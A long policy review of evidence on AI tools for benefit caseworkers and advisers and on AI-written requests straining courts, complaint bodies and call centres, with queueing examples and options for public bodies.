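Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons why caseworkers didn't use the chatbot more. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred the official websites. Caseworkers also worried about passing on outdated rules and wanted to see when Nava had last updated each answer. The chatbot lacked local information such as nearby shelters, which a caseworker may need more often than details of SNAP law. Those who liked it used it to check which documents a client needed while the client was still in the room.

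Forty per cent of survey respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Nava's satisfaction score, which is the percentage of keen users minus the percentage of unenthusiastic ones, was 11, so about 29% must have been unenthusiastic.

The answers required the reading ability of a 15- to 18-year-old. Policy manuals are even harder to read, but US guidance recommends text that a 13- or 14-year-old can follow. A caseworker can explain a difficult answer in simpler words, but many clients would struggle if she just forwarded it.

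The pilot's findings on administrative burden were inconclusive. The chatbot may have reduced the learning and psychological costs borne by caseworkers rather than clients, but too few people took part and too few completed the final survey to be sure. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's short summary of the evaluation, nevertheless says that the tool reduced learning costs.

The same summary repeats Nava's headline result, that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This is a relative gain, as accuracy in the experiment rose 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%, which is a little over 40% of the starting figure. A reader who took the 40% for percentage points would expect accuracy of almost 90%.

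The 40% also doesn't measure Nava's chatbot in use, because it comes from suggestions the researchers had prepared. Nava's own chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, but 76% when it had to answer in its own words, as it would for a real caseworker. That accuracy is between that of the worst group of chatbots in the experiment, which added 8 points, and that of the middle group, which added 24.

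### Officials in Colorado

Another experiment tested a model with government officials who decide claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Stanford researchers Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency that runs unemployment insurance in Colorado. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official has to send them questions. The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 46,000 examples of questions written by experienced officials. The model suggested topics to follow up and then drafted the questions for the official to edit.

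Eight officials used the tool in alternate weeks as they worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They produced 788 drafts. Quality reviewers compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones were written with the tool.

All eight officials said the tool was useful. But it saved only four seconds per draft on average, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. Officials who used it asked slightly more questions (an average of 4.3, compared with 3.8), which means a little more work for the people who answer them.

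In 90 comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent by 54% to 31%. They also preferred the questions that the eight officials in the trial wrote without AI to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These officials may have been unusually skilled, or may have written better questions because they had no backlog and knew they were part of a trial. Comparing the model's drafts only with the original questions would therefore have suggested that the model caused an improvement that officials also achieved without it.

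The tool may have helped weaker writers, but the evidence comes from only two officials, who said it often showed them topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred these officials' AI-assisted drafts, which caught up with their colleagues' drafts. Magesh and colleagues think the tool could be valuable when claims surge and an agency hires many inexperienced staff. That is plausible, but their trial did not include such staff.

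Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, the Colorado officials showed no sign of relying on AI too much or too little. They left 22% of the model's drafts unchanged, discarded about 1% and edited the rest, and reviewers judged that the edits improved the drafts. One reason may be that the officials were doing a familiar job and could see what a draft lacked, whereas the caseworkers had to judge rules they often didn't know. The Colorado trial was also a weaker test of over-reliance, because nobody planted mistakes in the drafts to see whether officials would catch them.

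Debt advisers have had encouraging results with another task they can easily check. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which a model drafted more than 500 letters confirming what an adviser had told a client. The advisers could tell whether a letter was right because they had just had the conversation. Over 45% of the letters were ready to send unedited, and another 47% needed no more than two or three minutes of editing.

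### Caddy and the supervisor's approval

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, tries to catch the model's mistakes by having a second person check its answers. Its Greater Manchester branch developed a tool called Caddy with the UK government's AI team. Trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when stuck, but Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that supervisors could no longer keep up.

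With Caddy, the adviser types the question into the office's chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add a comment. The adviser explains the answer to the client only after this review, and the client never deals with the AI.

In a pilot at six offices, supervisors approved 80% of the drafts, and the time to get an answer fell from ten minutes to four. The government's own account, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*, adds results from a randomised trial, in which advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the starting rates, since 1.5 times as likely could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

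A supervisor who misunderstands a rule may approve a draft that makes the same mistake. Supervisors know more than trainees, so they should catch more errors than the Los Angeles caseworkers did. But no published test of Caddy seems to have measured how many they miss.

In the pilot, a supervisor checked every answer, which took up the time of people who are in short supply. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice began to explore letting experienced ones do so. According to the government page *Building better frontline services*, Caddy now supports more than 40 local offices and sends answers for human checks "when needed". If that wording reflects a change from checking every answer, the pilot's results no longer fully apply.

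### Too few advisers, and mistakes in common

Advice organisations can't meet the demand they already have. In a survey of AdviceUK's members, 51% of the 188 organisations that replied had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity, and 89% said demand had risen since 2024. AdviceUK campaigns for more funding, and only 28% of its members replied, so the true shares may be lower. But its poll of the public also shows unmet demand. Among people who had sought free, independent advice, 31% had at least one problem for which they couldn't get help, were still waiting for it or had waited more than a month.

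How much a tool could shorten these queues depends on how often advisers need it. Suppose an adviser spends an hour on each client, and asking Caddy one question per client saves her six minutes each time. She can then see ten clients in the time that nine used to take. If she asks only one question a week, like the average user in Nava's pilot, she saves six minutes a week and sees hardly any extra clients.

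Improving the advice that new staff give might matter more than saving time. AdviceUK's *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026) warns that experienced advisers are leaving for better-paid jobs. Chen and colleagues believe that chatbots help newer caseworkers most. But in the Los Angeles experiment, years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' scores, so the evidence for their view is thin.

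A model's wrong answer may do more harm when an adviser passes it on. In the AdviceUK poll, 47% of people said they would follow an advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, and 12% said they would follow the tool. A client who might have doubted a chatbot will probably believe the same answer from a person she trusts, and she may be the one who has to repay money if it is wrong.

A shared tool can also repeat a mistake. When advisers misremember rules, their errors differ and each affects a few clients. If 40 offices use one chatbot that has an income limit wrong, every client near that limit may get the same bad advice. But its developers can correct the mistake for everyone at once if someone notices it.

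On balance, the experiments support giving caseworkers a good chatbot for unfamiliar questions. Caseworkers in Los Angeles got about half of the hard questions wrong on their own, and about a quarter wrong with a chatbot that was 80–93% accurate. The case for using a chatbot on questions they already know well is much weaker.

A tool for advisers, however good, cannot help people who never reach an adviser. Among people in the AdviceUK poll who had a problem but did not seek advice, 25% did not know where to go and 21% were too embarrassed. Among those who did seek advice, 20% found that a service was only available online.

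Citizens Advice could test fairly cheaply whether the tools increase benefit take-up. More than 70 offices are waiting for Caddy. If a lottery decided which of them got it first, researchers could compare how many clients were awarded a benefit in offices with Caddy and in those still waiting.

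## Do AI-written requests shift work onto other people?

Officials in many countries say that AI-written letters, complaints and court papers are adding to their work, mostly because the documents are longer. They are probably right, but nobody has measured how much of the extra work AI causes, and only a small part of the evidence concerns benefits. The effect matters most in offices already close to their limit, where a few more requests a day can make everyone wait much longer, including people who have never used AI.

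### How researchers searched for surges

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. This excludes surges that the service absorbs easily or that have another cause, such as a recession. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. In almost all the cases they found, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves.

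More requests and longer requests are different problems. A chatbot may add a request by telling a tenant she can complain about her landlord. Even if she would have complained anyway, her complaint becomes more complex if the chatbot turns her half-page letter into twelve pages of legal argument. Limiting each person to one complaint would not make those complaints shorter.

The researchers looked at 13 kinds of service in 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then gathered evidence on nearly all of these, and one of the researchers decided which to keep. To qualify, a case had to meet three conditions:

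- AI could plausibly make it easier to submit requests to the service.
- There was evidence that demand had changed.
- A government source, or a reputable outside one such as a news outlet, attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 countries qualified, fewer than one in 25 of the services suggested. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with 42 cases showing both.

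### Why officials' word is not proof

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%); in the other 26, only outside sources did. An official who reads complaints every day can often recognise a chatbot's style, so the officials' accounts are reasonable evidence that people are using AI, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the surge. If people who would have complained anyway now use a chatbot to do it, AI-written complaints will become common without increasing the total. An agency that has cut staff or made more mistakes may also find it convenient to blame AI.

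Schmitz and colleagues reply that for these judgements to be wrong, many officials in different countries and services would have to be making the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news stories about AI and talk to one another, so their judgements may not be independent. The researchers also kept only cases that someone had attributed to AI, so 69% is not the share of surges that AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The researchers therefore make no claim about cause.

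They also think they have missed cases. AI-written text stands out in a long letter, but a date of birth or a rent figure looks the same whether a person or an AI entered it. If AI agents filled in thousands of extra online forms, officials might notice only that applications had risen.

### Four surges in official figures

The biggest surge is in US complaints about financial companies, the kind that Liang and colleagues searched for AI text. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and about 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026).

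AI probably explains only part of the rise in complaints. If Liang and colleagues' estimate of 17.7% applied to every complaint in 2024, AI helped with about 570,000, roughly a third of the year's increase of 1.6 million. Attributing even that third to AI assumes that none of those people would have complained without it. The estimate may be too low, but AI use would have to be about three times as common as estimated to account for the whole rise.

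Other explanations for the rise in complaints to the CFPB also have gaps. Experts quoted in American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* (2025) pointed to payment scams and to publicity about the government's attempt to dismantle the bureau. Complaints about domestic money transfers jumped to about 29,000 in the first half of 2025, but that is less than 1% of the year's total. According to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), 88% of complaints were about credit reporting.

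Most of the extra work from the surge went to banks and credit reporting companies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that the bureau sent 90% of the complaints to companies to answer and found 7% not actionable, and that only 0.03% were still waiting for the bureau itself by March 2026.

In England, the Housing Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about social landlords, has had a similar surge. Its cases rose by more than 500% in five years, to over 13,000, according to Property118's *Housing Ombudsman sets targets to tackle social housing complaints* (2026). The five years began before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have started the rise, though it may have added to it since. An earlier annual review, described in Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman reveals “sobering” 323% rise in severe maladministration findings*, attributed a "huge spike" to poor housing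 conditions, new laws, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who had lived in a mouldy flat.

Germany's social courts hear disputes about unemployment support, disability and social insurance, so they provide the evidence most closely related to benefits. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI. Other courts' own figures show smaller increases. New cases in Gelsenkirchen rose 15%, from 6,636 to 7,653, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). Saxony's three social courts received 8.2% more cases, mainly in disputes about benefits, according to Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*.

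Judges in Gelsenkirchen increasingly report AI-written submissions, but the court says people rarely label them, so the judges are estimating. When asked in the Bundestag whether AI-written filings were also increasing in other kinds of court, Germany's federal government said it had no concrete findings. The rise in new cases also follows a long decline. The welfare association VdK (2026) calculates from official statistics that the social courts received 182,099 fewer new cases in 2024 than in 2010. The courts may have lost judges over the same period, so the fact that they used to handle more cases doesn't show that they can cope now.

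Urgent applications cause the most alarm. They ask a court for a quick provisional ruling, for example to restore a benefit. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* has a section on how AI has increased the number of these cases. In August 2026 the president of Germany's highest social court warned in an interview with the newspaper taz that AI-written filings could block the justice system.

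UK councils have so far given few figures on AI-written requests and have mostly reported impressions. Newport City Council describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints (Thomas, 2026, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload*). Rhondda Cynon Taf council's annual social services report noted an increase in complaints that were probably written by AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article, gives a few figures. An association of council lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times as long, and that the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025/26, but this was only 5% above the previous peak. Requests seem to have increased far more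 in length than in number.

For *Generative complaints*, the journalist Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend in complaints. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role. Rosenbaum calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal" but would be surprised if AI had played no part, since popular chatbots tell people where to complain and offer to draft the letter.

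### How much of the evidence concerns benefits?

Only nine of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected (11%) fall under benefits and social protection. This slightly understates the share, because they classified the German social court cases under justice and a Brazilian disability benefit case under employment. Adding those two makes at least 11 of 84, or 13%. The Brazilian case involves people submitting fake medical certificates made with AI, not honest claimants getting help with writing.

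There is more evidence about appeals than about first claims. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore writes that UK benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. But the number of people claiming disability benefits also grew over those years, and more decisions lead to more appeals with or without AI. Rosenbaum's figures include the Independent Case Examiner, which reviews complaints about how DWP has treated people, not whether they qualify for a benefit.

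None of the American, British or German figures above counts first claims. A surge in long SNAP applications is unlikely, because the form mostly asks for facts such as names, wages and rent, which a chatbot can't make much longer. Longer applications are more likely for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), because its PIP2 form asks for long written answers. If claimants sent three times as much text, assessors would have more to read even if the number of claims stayed the same. There seem to be no published figures on whether this has happened.

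Delays also do more harm with benefits than with most other requests. Someone who waits an extra month for SNAP may run out of food, whereas the same wait for a reply about parking is only annoying.

### How delay spreads through a queue

A small rise in requests can cause a large rise in waiting. Take an invented office that can handle an average of 100 cases a day. Cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and go through in order of arrival. In the simplest textbook model of a queue:

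average time in the system, in days = 1 / (100 − cases arriving per day)

| Cases arriving per day | Average time in the system | Average number of cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

A rise from 90 to 99 cases a day is 10%, but the average case then takes ten times as long. An office uses its quiet hours to catch up after busy ones, and at 99 cases a day it has almost no quiet hours left. Above 100, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. With 105 arrivals a day, the office falls five cases further behind each day and has about 500 waiting after 100 working days.

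Longer requests can cause the same delays even if their number doesn't increase. If 90 cases still arrive each day but each takes 10% longer to handle, the office can finish only about 91 a day. The average time then rises from 0.1 days to 1.1 days, slightly more than if nine extra cases arrived each day. This is a reason to take the reports about length seriously even where the number of requests has barely changed.

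AI-written requests could also save the office time. If clearer writing made each case 5% quicker to handle, the office could take 95 cases a day instead of 90 with no added delay. Whether AI lengthens the queue depends on whether the extra cases take more time than the clearer writing saves, and an official could find out by timing AI-written and other cases.

Many real offices start with a backlog, so the wait there depends less on this year's increase in requests than on earlier increases. The higher social court for Berlin and Brandenburg received 3,648 cases in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and completed 3,543, according to Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026). Its backlog therefore grew by 105 cases, or about 11 days' work at that rate. But the court had started the year with 3,850 unfinished cases, or about 13 months' work, so AI can't be responsible for much of the wait.

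### When callers ring back

The textbook model also assumes, unrealistically, that each case arrives once. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies SNAP call centres in Missouri, where people who couldn't get through tried again, using call records disclosed in a lawsuit against the state. Applicants had to complete an interview within 30 days, usually by ringing a call centre, and many never got through. One plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, and a judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

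Standard formulas for staffing a call centre assume that a caller who hangs up is gone for good, which makes hanging up a kind of relief for the system. SNAP applicants can't take their business elsewhere, so most ring back. In simplified form, the researchers' model is:

calls per day = new applicants + people renewing + people ringing back within hours + people ringing back days later

The last group includes people who reached an official but then had to find another document. When the queue is longer, more people hang up and more calls come in later.

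An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 110 new people ring each day, staff can answer 100 calls, and 80% of those who fail to get through ring back the next day. Leaving out renewals and document calls:

unanswered calls per day = (new callers − calls answered) / share who give up

This gives (110 − 100) / 0.2, or 50 unanswered calls a day. The centre has capacity for all but ten people a day, but it receives 150 calls and leaves a third unanswered. If callers became more persistent and only 10% gave up, unanswered calls would double to 100 a day. Ten people a day would still give up without an interview, because staff would answer no more calls than before.

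An AI agent that redialled all day could therefore help its owner get through without helping applicants as a whole, because it would mainly take places in the queue from people who dial for themselves. Schmitz and colleagues list follow-up calls and checking a case's progress among the tasks that agents may take over, though they found no sign of this happening yet.

In one of the Missouri call centres, 52 staff spent an average of 22 minutes on each call. Over a nine-hour day they could answer about 1,280 calls, but about 2,930 came in. Callers who got through had waited almost two hours. Using a model, Daw and colleagues estimated that only 623 of the calls came from new applicants. The rest were renewals, follow-ups and repeat attempts. The call records didn't distinguish between these, so the researchers inferred the repeat calls from court testimony and patterns in daily call volumes.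 Repeat attempts don't fully explain the long waits, because another centre had a similar ratio of total to new calls but waits of under two minutes.

This call centre would need 174 staff to keep the share of callers who hang up below 10%, according to the researchers' model, compared with 107 under the standard model. The paper's headline figure, that the standard model can underestimate the staff needed by 84%, comes from the quietest centre, where that model fitted the observed waits very badly. In the two busiest centres, the shortfall was 39% and 9%.

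The study does not examine AI, but it suggests where AI would add pressure. Each additional SNAP application generally requires an interview, so a tool that makes applying easier but leaves the interview unchanged sends more people to the same phone line. But a chatbot that correctly explains which documents to send could prevent some repeat calls. In the researchers' model, making calls 10% quicker helps as much as adding 10% more staff.

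### Who does the extra work, and who waits?

Using a chatbot to write a request saves the sender time, but an official may spend more time reading it. Local Government Lawyer points out that public bodies often have to consider and answer every request properly, so they can't skip the parts that look machine-made. German courts have the same duty. The judges' association NRV (2026) complains that AI-written submissions are partly irrelevant and sometimes false, yet judges must still check them carefully. Looking up a false citation that a chatbot generated in seconds takes perhaps half an hour.

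This extra work also takes staff away from other people's cases. The law firm CMS makes this point about information requests in *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that workloads at UK public bodies are growing without extra budget. The Housing Ombudsman, by contrast, has raised the annual fee that landlords pay for each home from £8.03 to £9.64 because complaints keep rising (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). Social landlords get most of their income from rent, so tenants who never complain may bear part of the cost.

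There is less evidence about charities and other helpers. In Missouri, legal advocates waited in the SNAP phone queue for hours before the line cut them off, and an adviser on hold may be unable to see another client. Caseworkers for UK members of parliament do similar work to charity caseworkers, and their union, GMB, says cases at some offices have at least doubled. One told the Guardian that about half of the office's emails now involve AI, according to 凤凰网. AdviceUK's members have also seen demand rise, but there is no evidence that AI is the reason. Some clients may have come because an AI-written claim went wrong, while other people may have solved their problem with a chatbot and not needed an adviser.

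Claimants without AI wait longer when AI brings in more claims, because everyone shares the same queue. In the invented office, suppose 90 people a day would have claimed anyway and AI brings in nine more. The total wait for each day's claimants rises from nine days to 99. Of the 90 added days, 81 fall on people who would have claimed anyway and nine on the newcomers.

Those 90 people might include some AI users, who have saved time on the form. Someone who spent three evenings writing an appeal without AI gets nothing in return for the longer wait. Older and poorer people use AI least, so they are more likely to be in this position, and the wait is hardest on people with no savings.

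### Are the extra requests valid?

Many of the extra requests may come from people who were entitled to something all along but had given up on getting it. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a UK charity that builds tools for dealing with public bodies, says governments have long relied on the effort of making a request to keep demand down. If the extra requests do come from these people, AI is bringing governments work they should have been doing already. Loosemore makes a similar argument in Computer Weekly and expects much of the new demand to be legitimate and some of it fraudulent.

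The case for AI help is stronger for benefits than for most other requests. When two neighbours use AI to write longer and longer letters for and against a planning application, one of them must still lose, and the council has more to read for the same decision. A pensioner who claims Pension Credit adds to the queue but doesn't reduce what other pensioners receive. The Pennsylvania experiment also supports the case for help with benefits. Telephone help brought in many more SNAP applications without lowering the approval rate, so the additional applicants were about as likely to qualify as the people who had applied on their own.

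However, the Pennsylvania researchers chose people who probably qualified, and trained staff completed the forms, whereas a chatbot will help anyone who asks. Schmitz and colleagues note that claimants in the German social courts now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, with no evidence that their chances have improved.

Valid claims also cost the government money when they succeed. DWP bases its spending forecasts partly on past take-up, so a large rise in successful claims would leave a gap in the budget. A government that complains about AI-written claims may be worried about this as well as about its staff's workload. Workload can be measured by the hours staff spend reading claims, but the effect on spending has to be measured by the awards made.

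The overall success rate can fall even when many of the additional requests are valid, so a fall is not enough to tell valid demand from wasted effort. Suppose a tribunal heard 1,000 appeals a year and allowed 600 before people began using AI to write them, and now hears 1,300 and allows 720. The success rate has fallen from 60% to 55%. But if the original 1,000 appeals would have done as well as before, 120 of the 300 additional appeals succeeded, or 40%. Those 120 people would otherwise have gone without money they were owed.

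Published figures can't yet settle the question. Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung 2025* reports that the share of claims that at least partly succeeded at this German social court fell from 37.1% to 33.8% in 2025. The fall is weak evidence about the recent rise in cases, because cases at Detmold take an average of 19.4 months, so most of the 2025 decisions must have concerned claims from 2024 or earlier. If the number of cases decided had risen by 15%, as new cases did in Gelsenkirchen, the additional ones would have succeeded only about 12% of the time, which would point to weak claims. In England, complaints to the Housing Ombudsman kept rising in 2024–25, while the share of its findings that faulted landlords fell by only two percentage points (Housing Ombudsman, 2025). This suggests that most of the added complaints were sound, although the figure excludes those that never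 reached a finding.

Courts and benefit agencies could help answer this question by keeping better records. They could group outcomes by the month a claim arrived instead of the month it was decided, and record how long staff spend on each case. They could ask claimants whether a person or AI helped them, making clear that the answer won't affect the claim. They could also count people who didn't qualify separately from procedural denials, where the claimant missed a document or an interview. A rise in procedural denials would be a sign that valid claims were arriving faster than the office could deal with them.

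Even these records would not show who would have claimed without AI. To find out, an agency could offer a drafting tool to a random half of the people it refuses, then compare the two halves' appeals, wins and use of staff time. If the people offered the tool appealed more often and won nearly as large a share of those appeals, most of the added work would come from valid appeals. If cases took as long as they do in Detmold, a typical case in a trial that began in January 2027 would not finish until at least the summer of 2028.

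## How can public bodies handle more requests without shutting people out?

Fees and identity checks are among the quickest ways to reduce a surge in requests, but they make requests harder to send, so they tend to stop people who already find forms hard. Asking for less information, or paying a benefit without an application, can help both claimants and officials, but such reforms often take years. In the United States, a 2025 law is giving states a financial reason to ask for more information.

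### Which services are most exposed?

Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk in services, such as courts and tax offices, that offer people money and have relied on complicated procedures to hold down demand. They list 13 factors that might predict how likely a surge in requests is and how much strain it would cause. A surge is more likely where AI can do the hard part of a request and there is no limit on how many requests a person may send. It causes more strain where the law obliges officials to examine every request, or where officials have budgeted on the assumption that many entitled people won't claim. Nobody has yet tested how well these factors predict surges.

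Benefit appeals look very exposed by these criteria. Winning one can be worth thousands of pounds, and the court must read everything it is sent. In some German cases, that has included letters of more than 4,000 pages. A claim for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), with its long written answers, has more of these features than a SNAP application.

The researchers think services are unlikely to collapse, because governments can add barriers quickly. They worry more about those barriers than about collapse. In 56% of the 84 cases, governments had responded to the surge, mostly with narrow measures such as guidance on using AI.

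### Barriers that go up quickly

Fees deter people who are short of money, whether or not their request is sound. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. Many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications. Fining people whose applications fail, instead of charging everyone a fee, would deter people who qualify but aren't sure that they do.

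When objections to property valuations surged, the Netherlands took the narrower step of stopping intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain requests. Homeowners can still object, but those who relied on such a firm have lost that help.

Limits on access can block people with legitimate requests. During a consultation on energy policy, Japanese authorities blocked submissions by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Everyone on a library's Wi-Fi may share one address, as may all of a charity's clients. If a benefits agency used the same method, a caseworker who sent twenty applications in an afternoon might be mistaken for a bot. CAPTCHAs can also stop blind applicants, and they no longer reliably keep software out.

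A length limit would help a court that receives 4,000-page letters, but not an office that receives thousands of short ones. When a go-kart track in Sydney risked losing its lease, its operators appealed for support on social media, and people used AI to help send the council 3,682 submissions, compared with a previous record of 800. According to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, the submissions totalled 345,000 words, or about 94 each. On the PIP2 form, a limit would be hardest on someone with several conditions who can't tell which details matter. A claimant with a chatbot could ask it to shorten her answer, so the limit might increase the advantage of using AI.

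Fixed templates with tick boxes and short fields leave chatbots little room to pad, and people don't have to compose anything. Software can also check the answers. South Korea's civil courts, for example, now have a service that verifies case numbers, which should catch some that chatbots invented. But a template can shut out people whose difficulties don't match the boxes, such as someone claiming Personal Independence Payment for a condition that comes and goes. They would still need space to explain, or someone to phone.

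Schmitz and colleagues favour identity checks over other barriers. If an agency knows who is applying, it can limit the number of requests per person and fill in details it already holds. But the checks are likely to block people without a passport, a suitable phone or a credit history. Recent US laws on proof of citizenship carry the same risk, though they have nothing to do with AI. In 2026 at least seven states, including Tennessee and Iowa, passed laws that require US citizens who apply for SNAP to document their citizenship or have it checked against a federal database, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). A citizen who has lost her birth certificate could go without food assistance while she replaces it.

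Ceredigion council in Wales has responded without adding a barrier. In its new complaints policy, the council accepts that residents may use AI but asks them to check the result, because some complaints cite laws that don't apply in Wales (Wallace, 2026, *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Someone who reads little can't easily do that check, but the council does not propose to reject complaints for using AI. The council also gave staff five working days instead of two to acknowledge information requests, so everyone may wait slightly longer.

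### Letting software handle the requests

Governments introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases. In the UK, such tools analyse comments on local planning, and in Brazil they help detect AI-generated medical certificates. Sorting letters by subject requires no extra work from the sender. Fraud detection is riskier, because a genuine certificate might look suspicious if someone photographed it badly on a cheap phone. Agencies would need a quick way for a person to correct such mistakes.

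Tools that suit consultations may not suit disputes about benefits. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for governments to build capacity instead of barriers, recommends software that treats ten thousand letters making the same point as one view. This is reasonable when a council wants to know what residents think. But if ten thousand people say that an agency wrongly stopped their benefit, the agency owes each of them a decision.

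Governments could also build official interfaces for AI agents. An agent would send a claimant's date of birth, rent and wages as labelled data instead of navigating a website. The agency's system could immediately reject a phone number with too many digits and list any missing documents. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends such structured interfaces, together with digital identity. Agencies would also need a way to check whom an agent represents, which Australia still lacks. People without an agent would benefit only if charities and telephone staff could use the interface too.

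### Asking people for less

Shorter forms and reused data help people who would otherwise be shut out. Oregon's merged application cut the time to apply for three benefits from 80 minutes to as little as 15. In a college aid experiment by Bettinger, Long and colleagues, tax preparers filled in part of the aid form from a family's tax return and helped with the rest. College enrolment rose by eight percentage points, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the reused data from that of the help.

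Easier forms also bring in more requests. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study in which an app for requesting city services in Boston raised the number of reports by 33%. To keep the total work the same, staff would then have to handle each request in 25% less time. A shorter form reduces an office's workload only if it also makes cases quicker to decide, for example because wages come straight from tax records and staff don't have to read them off a blurred payslip.

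Automatic enrolment removes the application, and Kleinman found that it raised SNAP take-up more than other ways of simplifying enrolment. It works best where eligibility depends on facts the state already holds. Pennsylvania could use its Medicaid records to identify 30,000 older people who probably qualified for SNAP, so it could presumably have filled in much of their applications. Eligibility for PIP depends partly on facts that no database records, such as how often a claimant can cook safely, so someone still has to ask the claimant.

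Old or wrong data can also lead to overpayments that people have to repay. A safer version would show the claimant the information the state holds about her and let her confirm it by phone or post. If she doesn't reply, an official could ring her before refusing the claim.

Governments rarely make such changes during a surge. Schmitz and colleagues counted 13 redesigns among their cases, all small. Bigger reforms often need new laws and cooperation between agencies. They can also strain a budget set for low take-up, and a government that can't find more money may cut the benefit for everyone.

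### Phones, paper and advisers

Requiring office appointments would stop AI agents, but it would also shut out people who are housebound. Optional appointments help people who can't use the website, as the contrast between Virginia and Indiana suggests. Closing the website in response to a surge in requests would shut out people who can't travel or write by hand.

A right to apply by phone only helps people if someone answers. The busiest Missouri call centre that Daw and colleagues studied would have needed about 122 more staff to keep most callers from hanging up. At $40 an hour including benefits, which is probably too high for call centre staff, they would cost around $10 million a year. TNO warns that AI agents with synthetic voices could already contact public services by phone as well, so an agency might need to reserve some appointments for people referred by a charity.

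Paper forms need fair deadlines. For example, the four weeks allowed for the PIP2 could start when the form arrives. People who can't write need an adviser's help instead of a paper form. The best published figure for the cost of such help is from Pennsylvania, where letters backed by telephone assistance cost about $60 for each additional person enrolled in SNAP. Face-to-face help with a PIP2 form would surely cost more.

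### Medicaid's new work rule

The US budget law of July 2025, often called H.R. 1, adds to what claimants must prove by requiring some people on Medicaid to show that they work or study. The requirement applies only in states that expanded Medicaid to more adults, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026).

Adults aged 19 to 64 in this group must show that they spend 80 hours a month working, volunteering or in a work programme, or that they study at least half-time. A monthly income of $580, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage, also counts. *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (Paluzzi, 2026), a guide from a private benefits company, lists exemptions for people who are pregnant, medically frail, or caring for a disabled person or a child aged 13 or younger.

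States must apply the rule by January 1, 2027, and a few already do. But on November 13, 2026, the federal government offered states an optional grace period (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). Before July 2027, states that accept it will not deny or end coverage for otherwise eligible people because they fail to meet the rule. When someone could lose coverage therefore depends on where they live.

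An exemption protects people only if the state knows they qualify. Wage records can show that someone earns $580 a month, but they miss a cleaner who earns the same amount in cash. Political Wire's *States Not Ready for Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) quotes a Politico report that in late October, Missouri had no way to verify automatically who was too ill to work, and Louisiana did not know how to check who was in school. Someone who is too ill to get a doctor's letter might therefore lose her health insurance.

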